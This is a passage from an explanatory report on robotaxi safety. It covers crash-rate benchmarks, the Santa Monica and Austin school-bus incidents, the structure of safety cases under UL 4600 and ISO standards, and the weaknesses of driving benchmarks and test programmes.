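The average driver may also be too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate does not make a fleet "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. How much this matters depends on the size of the reduction. Suppose these drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half of the serious crashes. Everyone else then has 56% of the average rate. A fleet with a serious-crash rate 95% below average would still have a rate 91% lower than these better drivers, but a fleet only 35% below average would have a rate about 17% higher than theirs.

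State road safety officials defend the lower bar. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* argues that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. This is a good argument for allowing a fleet that prevents deaths, but a weaker one for leaving a known fault unrepaired, because the company could fix the fault and keep the benefit.

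The hardest objection to answer concerns rare, severe events. The statistics assume that crashes are independent, which is roughly true for human drivers. But thousands of robotaxis can run the same software, and one bad update could make many of them fail in the same way within hours. A clean record before the update would not help predict this. Waymo's evidence on fatal crashes comes mainly from simulation, in which its system avoided most reconstructed collisions. Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as delaying an ambulance.

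Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could also add traffic, which might reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public. At 18% of the human injury rate, though, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. The concern is more serious when passengers would otherwise have taken a train, because every robotaxi mile then adds to road traffic.

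### Tesla and the other operators

None of these comparisons can rank Waymo against its competitors. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but calculating their crash rates would require knowing how many miles each company drove.

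Even if Tesla had driven all of its announced 10 million miles without a supervisor and had no serious-injury crash, that record could easily be luck, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance at Waymo's benchmark rate. Crashes causing any injury would be more informative, since human drivers would have had about 38. Tesla could make that comparison possible by publishing its driverless miles separately, by city.

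Researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that occur. Jang used an AI model to sort all operators' crash reports into the categories used for human crashes. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

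In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without the largest operator the figure was 14, with an interval from 0 to 45, so it is little help in judging any single smaller company. A fleet can also have a low share of one crash type because it has more crashes of other types.

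### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large Chevrolet Suburban.

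The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended 12 metres earlier. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the collision.

Waymo stated that its car had slowed to below 6 mph when it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account includes neither figure. The human figure comes from Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which estimates how soon a sober person who is looking at the danger would respond. This is a much higher standard than the average driver. In simulations reported by The Verge in 2022, the NIEON model avoided 62.5% of crashes, compared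 with 75% for Waymo's system.

If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the modelled driver takes 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph, and the car takes 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. Waymo's figures therefore imply that its car began to brake about two metres, or a quarter of a second, before an attentive person would have. That is a real advantage at these speeds, because a slower impact is much less likely to cause a serious injury.

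The opposing view is that a careful driver would have been going more slowly before the girl appeared, because school was about to start and a line of vehicles hid anyone stepping out between them. If the modelled driver needs one second to respond, Waymo's figures imply that the girl was 8.8 metres ahead when she came into view. At 10 mph, the same driver would travel 4.5 metres while responding and 1.2 metres while braking, and would stop about three metres short of her. If the response takes only half a second, the figures imply that the girl was closer, but the slower driver would still stop 1.5 metres short.

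Waymo's comparison gives the modeled attentive driver the same starting speed as the car, so it tests only how well the car reacted to danger. A competent and careful driver also anticipates danger. The car could therefore outperform the model and still fail the stricter criterion of matching a competent and careful driver.

Waymo's defenders can fairly answer that 17 mph was already well below the limit, and that a car can't drive very slowly past every line of stopped vehicles. Observers could measure how fast careful drivers pass such a line outside a school at drop-off time. Waymo could then add that speed to the model and test whether its cars approach a hidden danger as cautiously as a careful driver does.

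## Building the safety argument

Once a company has set its safety targets, it has to argue that its service meets them. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) say in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that many carmakers write this argument last, from whatever evidence the project has produced. They recommend developing the argument together with the vehicle, so that a claim nobody can support leads to a design change rather than a late rewrite. The work starts with defining the service and ends with recording the risk that remains, but a hazard discovered late can send engineers back to the beginning.

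### Defining the service and the people in it

A safety case starts by stating what it covers: the vehicle, the software version, the ODD, the size of the fleet and the job of each person involved. If the case covers only the car, every claim in it can be true while the service is unsafe. Waymo's case covers its whole driverless ride service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*.

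Aurora writes a separate safety case for each way of operating the vehicles. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims it had to support for driving with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 for driving without one. The number rises to about 550 when customers own and run the vehicles.

UL 4600, the best-known standard for safety cases, assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle during normal driving. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), does not cover how much people reduce or add risk by driving or supervising. A company that wants to credit a test driver with preventing crashes therefore needs evidence from outside the standard of how reliably that driver prevents them. Uber had no such evidence when it relied on its operator in Tempe.

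Remote assistants are harder to fit into the safety case. UL 4600 allows a case to include services and support processes that affect safety, so an assistance centre belongs in it. But the standard assumes that normal operation needs no human intervention, while Waymo's cars routinely stop for remote help. A cautious company would not rely on its assistants to prevent harm, but would still account for the harm they could cause. It would have to show that the car stays safe if nobody answers or the answer is wrong. If it can't, the assistants become a safety-critical part of the system, and the company has to justify their error rate in the case.

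The car also has to be safe while it waits for remote assistance. SAE J3016 describes this assistance as help for an automated driving system that has met a situation it cannot manage. Brettin and colleagues point out that such a situation may involve an unreasonable risk before a remote assistant responds.

### Finding the hazards

The usual method in the car industry is hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Engineers list what the system does, how each function could fail, and the situations in which the failure would matter. Under ISO 26262 they then rate each combination for severity (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (exposure, 1 to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, 1 to 3). The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into a class of engineering rigour, but adding the three scores gives the same result. A total of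 10 requires the strictest class, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 require classes C, B and A respectively, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault could release the brakes while a car is waiting for a school bus. A child could die, so severity is 3. Cars spend less than 1% of their driving time in this situation, so exposure is 2. If an attentive driver could easily brake, controllability is 1 and the total is 6. If the driver's seat is empty, controllability is 3 and the total rises to 8, which requires class B.

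HARA in this form looks for malfunctions, but the NTSB has reported none in the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, in which the car acted on an agent's wrong answer. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to such cases. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, describe it as a technique for identifying hazardous control actions and the scenarios behind them. Engineers draw a diagram of who sends commands or information to whom and what feedback comes back. Then they consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For a remote agent's answer about a school bus, the analysis might begin like this:

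| How the answer could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | The car waits in a junction and blocks an ambulance | A long queue for agents |
| It is wrong for the situation | The agent answers "No" while the stop arms are out | A confusing question or glare on the camera |
| It comes at the wrong time | "Signals off" arrives just after the driver has switched them on again | Network delay or a slow reply |
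| It stays in force too long | The car applies the same "No" when the bus stops again 100 metres later | Software that never discards old answers |

All four can happen when every component works as designed. But STPA does not give probabilities, so the company still has to measure how often agents answer wrongly or late. STPA also does not show how much engineering rigour a fault deserves, which HARA's ratings indicate. A robotaxi company therefore has good reason to use both.

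### What each standard contributes

No single standard covers a whole driverless service. Each of the five below would lead a company to look for different problems at the school bus.

| Standard | Subject | Example at the school bus |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic faults | A failed processor releases the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but perform too poorly | Low sun hides the flashing lights from a working camera |
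| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The training data contains too few buses of the local type |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of a complete ADS | Every component passes its tests, but the whole vehicle moves off too early |
| UL 4600 | What a complete safety case has to cover | The case contains no claim about wrong remote answers |

Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for level 3 and above, and recommend adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083. Koopman (2021), a principal contributor to UL 4600, calls it an umbrella over the others in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. UL 4600 lists topics that a company has to consider but does not prescribe what the safety case should look like. Its lists are deliberately incomplete, so a company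 that works through every topic can still miss a hazard specific to its own service.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers level 3 and 4 systems from design to use on the road. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, which would include many of today's robotaxis. It also excludes safety during development, including road tests with a safety driver. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety argument for AI components throughout their life. Loba and colleagues note that, according to the document, some operating conditions can invalidate a previously sound claim about an AI component.

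### From the top claim to the remaining risk

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. Loba and colleagues give the example of an automated truck that drives between freight depots and whose ODD excludes heavy snow. The claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. They started from a general template with two subclaims: that the truck correctly measures conditions such as snowfall and road type, and that it recognises from them that it has left the ODD.

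Both subclaims could be true of a truck that detects a snowstorm perfectly and drives on through it. The team therefore added a third subclaim, that recognising the exit makes the truck start a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. They also concluded that the template needed correcting. Their example suggests a simple way to check any claim that has been split into subclaims. If every subclaim could be true while the main claim is false, something is missing.

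Each claim at the bottom of the tree needs evidence. For a claim about snowfall, the evidence could be a comparison between the truck's classifications and independent weather measurements. At Aurora, managers assign each claim to a team, which has to produce the evidence and show how it supports the claim.

Reviewers then look for defeaters. A snowstorm that the truck failed to detect would directly contradict the claim. Other defeaters weaken the evidence, for example if the truck was tested only in dry powder but wet snow sticks to its sensors. A defeater can also break the link between evidence and claim. For example, a weather station beside the road may record light snow while a passing lorry throws up enough to blind the truck's sensors. The company has to answer each defeater, change the system or the claim, or record the doubt as remaining risk.

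Each recorded risk should also have someone responsible for it. At Waymo, any individual risk that remains above "very low" after countermeasures becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline, and the company must review and approve each one (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). Managers can also limit the risk of a new release by narrowing its ODD, introducing it gradually or capping the fleet's mileage. Halving the mileage roughly halves the expected number of dangerous events, but it doesn't make each encounter safer, such as when a car approaches a child at a bus stop. A mileage cap is therefore a reasonable response to uncertainty about a new system, but it is a poor way to deal with a known fault.

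### A worked branch: wrong advice at a school bus

The claim for this branch is that wrong remote advice does not lead the vehicle to pass a stopped school bus. Its terms must be defined before anyone can test it. "Wrong advice" includes an answer that was right when the agent gave it but is out of date when the car acts. A "stopped school bus" is one whose signals legally require the car to stop and stay stopped.

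The claim depends on five subclaims. The Austin incident provides a defeater for each of the first four, and the reports that followed raise doubt about the fifth.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Agents understand the question as the software interprets their answer | Trials of different wordings with the same recorded scenes | The question combined two questions, so "No" had two possible meanings |
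| Agents rarely give a wrong answer | Recorded scenes with known answers, mixed into normal work | An agent answered wrongly about a bus in clear daylight |
| Onboard checks hold the car after a wrong answer | Deliberately wrong answers in simulation and on a closed track | The car drove on although the stop arms were still out |
| The car stays stopped unless it has strong evidence that it may go | Tests with missing, late and contradictory answers | A single answer released a car that had stopped correctly |
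| The company detects wrong answers and illegal passes itself | Comparison of its records with video from the buses | The school district reported repeated passes to the authorities |

**Question design.** Tandon and colleagues argue that remote guidance must take a form the vehicle can interpret unambiguously. The question must also be unambiguous to the agent, which a company can test by giving agents the same scenes with different wordings. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a wording that produces 2% wrong answers from one that produces 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,300 answers to each. It also has to repeat the test when it changes the screen, because agents may read the same words differently beside another picture.

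**Operator error.** If agents make no mistakes on 150 independent scenes with active signals, the company can be 95% confident that their miss rate on such scenes is below 2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 scenes without a mistake. Agents who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual, so the test scenes should arrive through the normal queue. The test should also cover glare, partly hidden buses and the end of a long shift.

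**Onboard checks.** A fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a hazard, shows how much the argument depends on these checks. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 school buses with active signals. Its software asks an agent about 10% of them, agents wrongly answer "No" to 2% of those questions, and the onboard checks fail to hold the car in 5% of the cases with a wrong answer. The expected number of cars that pass because of wrong advice is then

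100,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10

The 5% figure must be estimated from scenes like those in which agents answer wrongly, because whatever misled the agent, such as low sun, may also have affected the software. If the checks fail in half of these scenes, 100 cars will pass the bus, even if the checks work almost perfectly in easy scenes. Engineers can reproduce difficult scenes in simulation and give the car a wrong answer each time. About 60 independent trials without a failure would support the 5% figure with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of scene tested.

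The car should stay stopped by default when an agent's answer is missing, late or in conflict with the car's own cameras. Testers can check this by cutting the connection, delaying an answer until the bus has switched its signals on again, or having two agents disagree. They also need to test how the wait ends. A car that never leaves a parked, empty bus satisfies this subclaim but blocks the street, so the safety case needs a separate branch on blocked traffic. Engineers who tune the software for only one branch can easily make it fail the other.

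**Monitoring.** Recordings from its cars can help a company count agents' wrong answers, which it cannot do by asking the same agents whether they were right. If the bus's stop arms retract a few seconds after an agent answered "No", the answer was probably wrong. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests proxies for quantities that a vehicle cannot measure directly while driving. In its example, engineers can track the chance of missing a pedestrian at a crosswalk through the perception model's uncertainty and conditions such as weather and time of day. Such proxies would miss a bus that the software is confidently wrong about.

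Video from the buses is a more independent check. Suppose bus cameras record 20 illegal passes by the fleet and the company's own monitoring found 12 of them. The monitoring then misses about 40% of passes, and the company should expect it to miss a similar share where buses have no cameras. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses have such cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. The number of these passes that Waymo had found by itself is not public.

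### What the real events do to the claim

The claim in the worked branch has no exceptions, so the Austin incident makes it false. A company could replace the claim with a limit, such as one wrong pass in a million stops, but would have to explain why that rate is acceptable for children crossing a road. It would also have to support that limit with tests that include the circumstances of the incident.

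Waymo's earlier repairs show why a safety case also needs evidence that a fix works. The company updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. The Austin school district told federal regulators of five more incidents that month, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo then agreed to a formal recall. The incident with the remote agent followed in January, and two days later a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, the NTSB reports.

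Koopman counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. The multiple is uncertain because it depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus. The January incident also does not prove that the recalled software still had its old fault. It matched Waymo's description of that fault, in which a car slows or stops for a bus and then continues, but repairing the driving software would not necessarily change what happens after a human answers "No". Either failure can lead a car to pass a stopped school bus, so a safety case that treated the software repair as proof that cars do not do this would have missed the danger from the human's answer.

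Koopman also asks whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, there was a gap in Waymo's monitoring or in its response to what it found. If a software change introduced it, the checks before release had failed, and the miles driven by earlier versions were poor evidence for this claim. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours until it had solved the problem, and Waymo declined. Stopping would have removed most of the exposure while engineers worked on the cause, but passengers would have had worse service at those times.

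### Published frameworks

Several companies have published frameworks that set out the main claims of a safety case without all the evidence. Any developer may adapt the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework from Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy (Wagner and Carlan, 2024).

| | Waymo | Aurora | Open Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No unreasonable risk | "Acceptably safe to operate on public roads" | Safe enough to operate in the ODD |
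| Main branches | Twelve acceptance criteria | Proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient, trustworthy | A responsible organisation, sound engineering, safe operation |
| Format | Tables in ordinary language | Tree of claims | Tree of claims |
| Made public | The method and criteria, but not the full argument or the targets | The top four levels | The top nine levels |

For every criterion, Waymo makes the same two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Separating them makes them harder to confuse. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, the car's reaction time helps determine whether it met the criterion, while the approach speed assumed for the model driver helps determine whether the criterion is reasonable.

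Waymo's method also reveals gaps in coverage, because it classifies each criterion by aspects of driving behaviour such as the severity of possible harm and whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one. Favarò and colleagues show that one of Waymo's main testing programmes, for collision avoidance, covers only conflicts that other road users start. A car that drives past a stopped school bus starts the conflict itself, so even a perfect score in that programme would not support the school bus claim.

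The branch on wrong remote advice fits awkwardly into Waymo's structure. The 2025 paper assigns its criterion for obeying traffic rules to the car's behaviour, while remote assistance belongs to operations. None of the twelve criteria is specifically about remote advice. Four broad ones do cover operations, including system safety and risk management, and Waymo also reviews whether its operations are ready before a release. The safety case could therefore cover the hazard, but somebody has to connect an operational cause to a driving error. In Aurora's framework, the hazard would probably fall under "proficient", which concerns driving without faults.

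Aurora's "continuously improving" branch requires the company to evaluate and resolve every identified safety problem that poses an unreasonable risk. One claim in the framework, which Aurora published as an example, is that the company measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. A bus-passing rate would be one such indicator. But a company could satisfy this claim by carefully measuring the wrong things, so it also needs to justify its choice of indicators.

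Open Autonomy starts from the problem that a new fleet has too few miles to prove a low death rate. Wagner and Carlan propose justifying deployment with a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from the road and a sound safety culture. They reject the argument that the initial standard can be low because later updates will fix the bugs. Their framework breaks hazards down into fault trees and gives each branch a budget of acceptable risk, which the company compares with what happens in service. The school bus calculation above is a small example of this approach. The framework does not yet include an argument for cybersecurity, which matters for any service that accepts commands over a network.

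Outsiders can use these publications to judge whether a company has considered the right questions, but not whether its answers are good, because the evidence remains private.

### Cars that accept instructions in words

The safety case for a vision-language-action model that takes instructions from users needs claims that none of these frameworks spells out. Yu and colleagues propose two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would pass every test of the first but be unusable.

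Engineers fill in the patterns using an extended version of hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or standing at an intersection, and work out what a dangerous instruction would do in each. They then add "safe events", in which the car should comply with the instruction, and describe the expected result. The same instruction can appear on both lists, depending on the traffic.

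Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, an experimental model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. They state this context in the safety case, including that the simulated pedestrians and vehicles behave randomly. Because real people don't behave randomly, the result is an example of how to structure a safety argument, not evidence that such a car would be safe on a street. They plan to add patterns for ambiguous and hostile instructions.

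The patterns would need another change to cover remote advice. In Austin, the agent gave a false answer to a factual question. The same "No" would have been correct if the bus had been parked and empty, so sorting instructions into safe and dangerous ones does not catch this error. The safety case would need a claim that the car checks whether the answer is true.

### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

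The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is, and to stop looking once every claim in the argument has some support. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic, has argued that the notation used to write safety cases can make this bias worse.

The standard warning about safety cases is the loss of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. The safety case had become a paperwork exercise and missed the danger. A robotaxi company that has driven hundreds of millions of miles could likewise assume its cars are safe from a hazard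 they rarely encountered in those miles.

Waymo's main remedy is to use tables with columns for limitations and counter-arguments beside each argument and its evidence. In the counter-arguments column, authors have to explain why they rejected the alternatives. They do not run the tests they write about, and a separate internal reviewer checks the result for bias. This is better than letting each team vouch for its own work, but all of these people work for Waymo, and an author can list only objections that are easy to reject. Wagner and Carlan invite outsiders to send in defeaters for their framework, but outsiders can only challenge the parts of an argument that are public. Data that the company does not control, such as video from school buses, can show that a convenient assumption is wrong, whoever reviews the case.

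A related danger is compliance only on paper. ISO 26262 requires a safety case that compiles the documents produced during development, but a company can collect them all without explaining why they show that the vehicle is safe. Loba and colleagues call this a "checklist" mentality and argue that it is no longer enough for automated driving. A reviewer can test for it by picking a document and asking which claim in the safety case would fail if the document had reported a bad result. If none would, the document does not support the safety argument.

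Most proposed remedies make the safety argument useful while engineers can still act on it. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* offers a method to counter confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact, and safety cases treated as paperwork. Wagner and Carlan want claims linked to the latest test results, so that engineers can see which arguments to review when the software changes. They admit that setting up these links takes a lot of time. A company would also need people with the authority to stop a release when a claim fails.

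It is less clear how much safety cases improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as the belief that companies always write safety cases at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also note that many people doubt the work is worth its substantial cost. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the argument does not imply the quality of the ADS. For the school bus, someone making a clear argument would at least have had to write down what the car does when the agent is wrong.

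## Testing the whole loop before release

Much of the evidence for a claim about school buses or work zones comes from tests, but some tests miss the most important mistakes. An open-loop test plays a recording to the software and compares its output with what the human driver did. Because the recording is fixed, the software's decisions don't change the next image. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the car, so it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

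### Why matching human drivers is not enough

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found this in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They scored planners from 0 to 100 on both tests. The open-loop score depends on how closely the planned path follows the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulated drives and covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The planners used the simulator's ground-truth data instead of sensor data, so perception errors did not affect the scores.

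| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | A small neural network that receives the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | A car-following rule more than 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, plus a network that adjusts the plan beyond the first two seconds | 84 | 92 |
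| Human replay | Repeats the human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open matched human drivers better than any other planner that had to work out its own path, although it had no information about other road users. Drivers mostly follow their lane at about their current speed, which makes their paths easy to predict. In closed loop, PDM-Open's small errors compounded, and in one example it steered off the road. In the same scene, IDM lost open-loop points for choosing a different lane from the human driver, but it stayed on the road.

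PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can improve without its driving improving. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Adjusting the rest of the plan doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but left the driving unchanged.

Even the human driver's recorded path scores only 80 when other cars react, compared with 94 when they repeat their recorded movements. The driver was responding to what those cars did at the time, and a fixed path cannot adapt when simulated cars do something else.

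The simulated traffic follows the same rule as the IDM planner, but this cannot explain the gap between IDM and PDM-Open. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, warns that the shared rule may give IDM an unfair advantage. However, IDM still scored 76 against PDM-Open's 50 when the other cars only replayed their recordings.

Newer systems show a similar mismatch. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods and found no reliable link between distance from the human path and closed-loop score. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst closed-loop score.

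Open-loop tests improve when they check for collisions and leaving the road instead of measuring distance from a human driver's path. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real recordings, does this, and its scores for eight methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their closed-loop scores, where 1 would mean the same order. But one method, SafeDrive, had the best collision record in NAVSIM and came third overall, then came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow progress. A safety case should therefore report collisions separately from any combined score.

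### What the benchmarks leave out

The closed-loop benchmark in that comparison was Bench2Drive, which runs in the open-source simulator CARLA. It has 220 short routes, each with one difficult event, such as a merge or a pedestrian stepping out. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A system that finished every route but hit a pedestrian on one in twenty would average 97.5.

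The best recent result comes from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which combined a trained driving model with separately programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. The system scored 97.7 and failed 16 of the 220 routes, slightly better than a rule-based expert that receives the true positions of everything in the scene. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes that the team kept out of development, the same approach scored only 52, though the driving model alone scored 25.

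Several features of Bench2Drive make high scores easier to reach. The routes are only about 150 metres long, and the test towns appear in the models' training data, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out. Huang and colleagues also used records of their Bench2Drive runs to improve their system.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models in unfamiliar situations using 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. In one scene, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from nearly perfect scores to zero, including one with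 lidar, which measures the wall's distance whatever is printed on it. In another scene, that model detected a vehicle blocking the road, which a perception test would have counted as a success, but still planned to drive at full speed.

The software that runs a benchmark can also distort the results. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides a model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. On a ten-route subset, switching this off cut UniAD's score from 53 to 20, but VAD, a similar model, still scored 52. A program that ignored every sensor and followed the route at 18 km/h scored 49. The benchmark's comfort score was also misleading, because it mostly measured how long a car stood still.

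Bench2Drive may also be a weak test of perception. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the best of five planners that received the true scene scored 65, and it lost only three points when features from a camera network replaced the true scene. The best camera-based model scored 87. The simulator's images may be too easy to interpret. Adding camera images to the true scene brought no consistent gain in CARLA, but it helped three of the five planners on NAVSIM, which uses real images.

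NAVSIM's second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), tries to combine real images with a test of recovery. It first scores a four-second plan made from a real scene. It then gives the planner images generated in advance from other positions the car might have reached, and gives most weight to results from the positions nearest the end of the first plan. A planner that drifts left is therefore tested on whether it can recover from there. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage.

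In this method, pedestrians still follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does, and the car commits to each plan for four seconds, in which it travels 56 metres at 50 km/h. Many published scores also omit the recovery stage. NAVSIM's main test set, navtest, uses only the first stage even in version 2, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). The two-stage set, navhard, has 450 scenes against navtest's 12,146, and all methods score markedly lower on it, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). The highest version 2 score that Wang and colleagues collected, 90.1, therefore means little unless the reader knows which set it came from.

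### A test programme in order

A company can start with tests that are cheap and easy to repeat, then move towards slower ones that are closer to the real service. The car at the cones is the example throughout.

| Stage | Example at the cones | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Compare detected cones with labelled images | How often one part makes mistakes | Whether those mistakes affect the drive |
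| Replay | Run new software on recordings of past closures | What changed since the last version | What would have followed a different decision |
| Simulation with reacting road users | Oncoming drivers slow down or speed up as the car creeps out | The consequences of decisions, in thousands of variations | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
| Hardware in the loop | The car's own computer processes the simulated scene | Delays and overload in the real computer | Real light, tyres and people |
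| Fault injection | Freeze a camera as the worker steps out | Whether monitors and fallback work | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Closed track | Use a real car, real cones and a dummy worker | Real sensing and braking | Rare events, since each run takes time to stage |
| Supervised road driving | Drive past real closures with a safety driver | Situations that engineers did not foresee | How the car would do alone |
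| Driverless release in stages | Start with a few cars in one district, in dry weather | The whole service, including remote staff | Rare faults, until the fleet has driven far enough |

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a stage name such as "hardware in the loop" does not specify which components were real. A report that a vehicle passed a hardware-in-the-loop braking test should therefore state whether the brakes were real or simulated.

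The safety driver's takeovers are the most informative moments of supervised driving, but each one prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done next. They can estimate this by rerunning the scene in closed-loop simulation. The estimate depends on the simulator, so it is weaker evidence than the recording of what happened before the takeover.

A staged release reveals frequent faults much sooner than rare ones. Suppose 20 cars each drive 200 miles a day for four weeks, or 112,000 miles in total. A fault that occurs on average once in 50,000 miles has an 89% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs once in a million miles has only an 11% chance. Four weeks without a fault can justify adding some cars, but that isn't enough evidence to support a claim about serious injuries.

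When a later stage of testing reveals a fault, engineers should add the scene to the tests in the earlier stages, so that every new software version has to pass it before reaching the road. But passing the scene that prompted a repair is weak evidence that the repair works in other scenes, so the test set also needs variations that the engineers who made the repair have not seen.

### Injecting faults

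In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault during a drive and compare the result with the same drive without it. They can alter data in software, for example by rotating a camera's image by one degree, or physically cut a cable or a power supply. They then record whether the system detected the fault, how long it took to respond and where the car ended up. A drive without a collision can still fail the test, because a car that never detected the rotated image may start its next trip with the same fault.

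Timing matters as much as the choice of fault. Suppose the approach to the cones takes 20 seconds, and a half-second camera freeze is dangerous only if it overlaps the one second in which the worker steps out. A freeze that starts at a random moment has a 7.5% chance of overlapping that second, so ten random injections have a 46% chance of all missing it. Starting the freeze at each tenth of a second takes 200 runs but guarantees that some of them overlap it.

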